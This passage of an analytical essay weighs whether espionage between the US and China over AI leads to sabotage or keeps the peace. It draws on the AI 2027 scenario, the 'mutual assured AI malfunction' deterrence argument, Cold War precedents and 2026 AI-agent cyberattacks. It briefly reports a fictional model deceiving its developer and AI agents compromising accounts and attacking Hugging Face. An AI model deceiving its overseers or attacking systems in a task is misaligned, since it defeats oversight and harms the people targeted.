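In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because China has isolated its computers. Both countries then move military forces near Taiwan. Later, the American developer finds signs that its newest model is deceiving it, but some officials think pausing is too risky because China is only months behind. The scenario illustrates how one step could lead to another, but it is not evidence that any of them will happen.

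Technology theft has led to sabotage before. In the early 1980s, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly told France which Western technologies his country was trying to steal. The CIA then arranged for the Soviets to obtain faulty chips and designs, according to Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the plan. Historians dispute a later claim that doctored software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline. The American agencies' advice to subtly alter a model's answers to suspected distillers is a mild version of the same tactic, because it makes the material they collect less useful.

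No government is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI project. The record therefore supports only the part of this theory about secrecy, though many of the companies' reasons for secrecy concern ordinary competitors.

### Can spying keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states can deter each other from building an AI powerful enough to dominate the others. Each state would hold back because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first secretly and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". It depends on espionage, because states need to know about a project before they can sabotage it.

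Spying sometimes eased fears during the Cold War. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had very few. That removed one reason for panic, although the United States continued to build missiles in large numbers. In 1972 the two countries agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance with arms treaties. Spying could also damage relations when it became public. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

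The comparison has an important weakness, because someone who copies a model's weights to see what it can do can also use the model, while someone who photographs a missile does not obtain the missile. Copying the weights would both reassure the spy and shrink the victim's lead. Reading only test results would be safer, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that in their model of an AI race, even information alone increases the danger. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, while one that is unsure may be more careful. Their model leaves out sabotage and negotiation, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on.

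The threat of sabotage also works badly if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, or whether there was one. Engineers could mistake a sabotaged training run for a bug, or blame a foreign state for their own mistake. AI agents make attacks harder to attribute. Lee describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 in which up to eight agents compromised at least 85 accounts. The Israeli firm that investigated could not determine which model the agents ran on, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not name a culprit. In the same month, Hugging Face waited five days to learn that OpenAI's models had attacked it. If the target had been a Chinese government laboratory, Beijing could have blamed Washington in that time.

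The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could help in such a case, because one government could quickly tell the other that an attack was an accident. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe the message. The channel would also let the two governments exchange information without stealing it. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.
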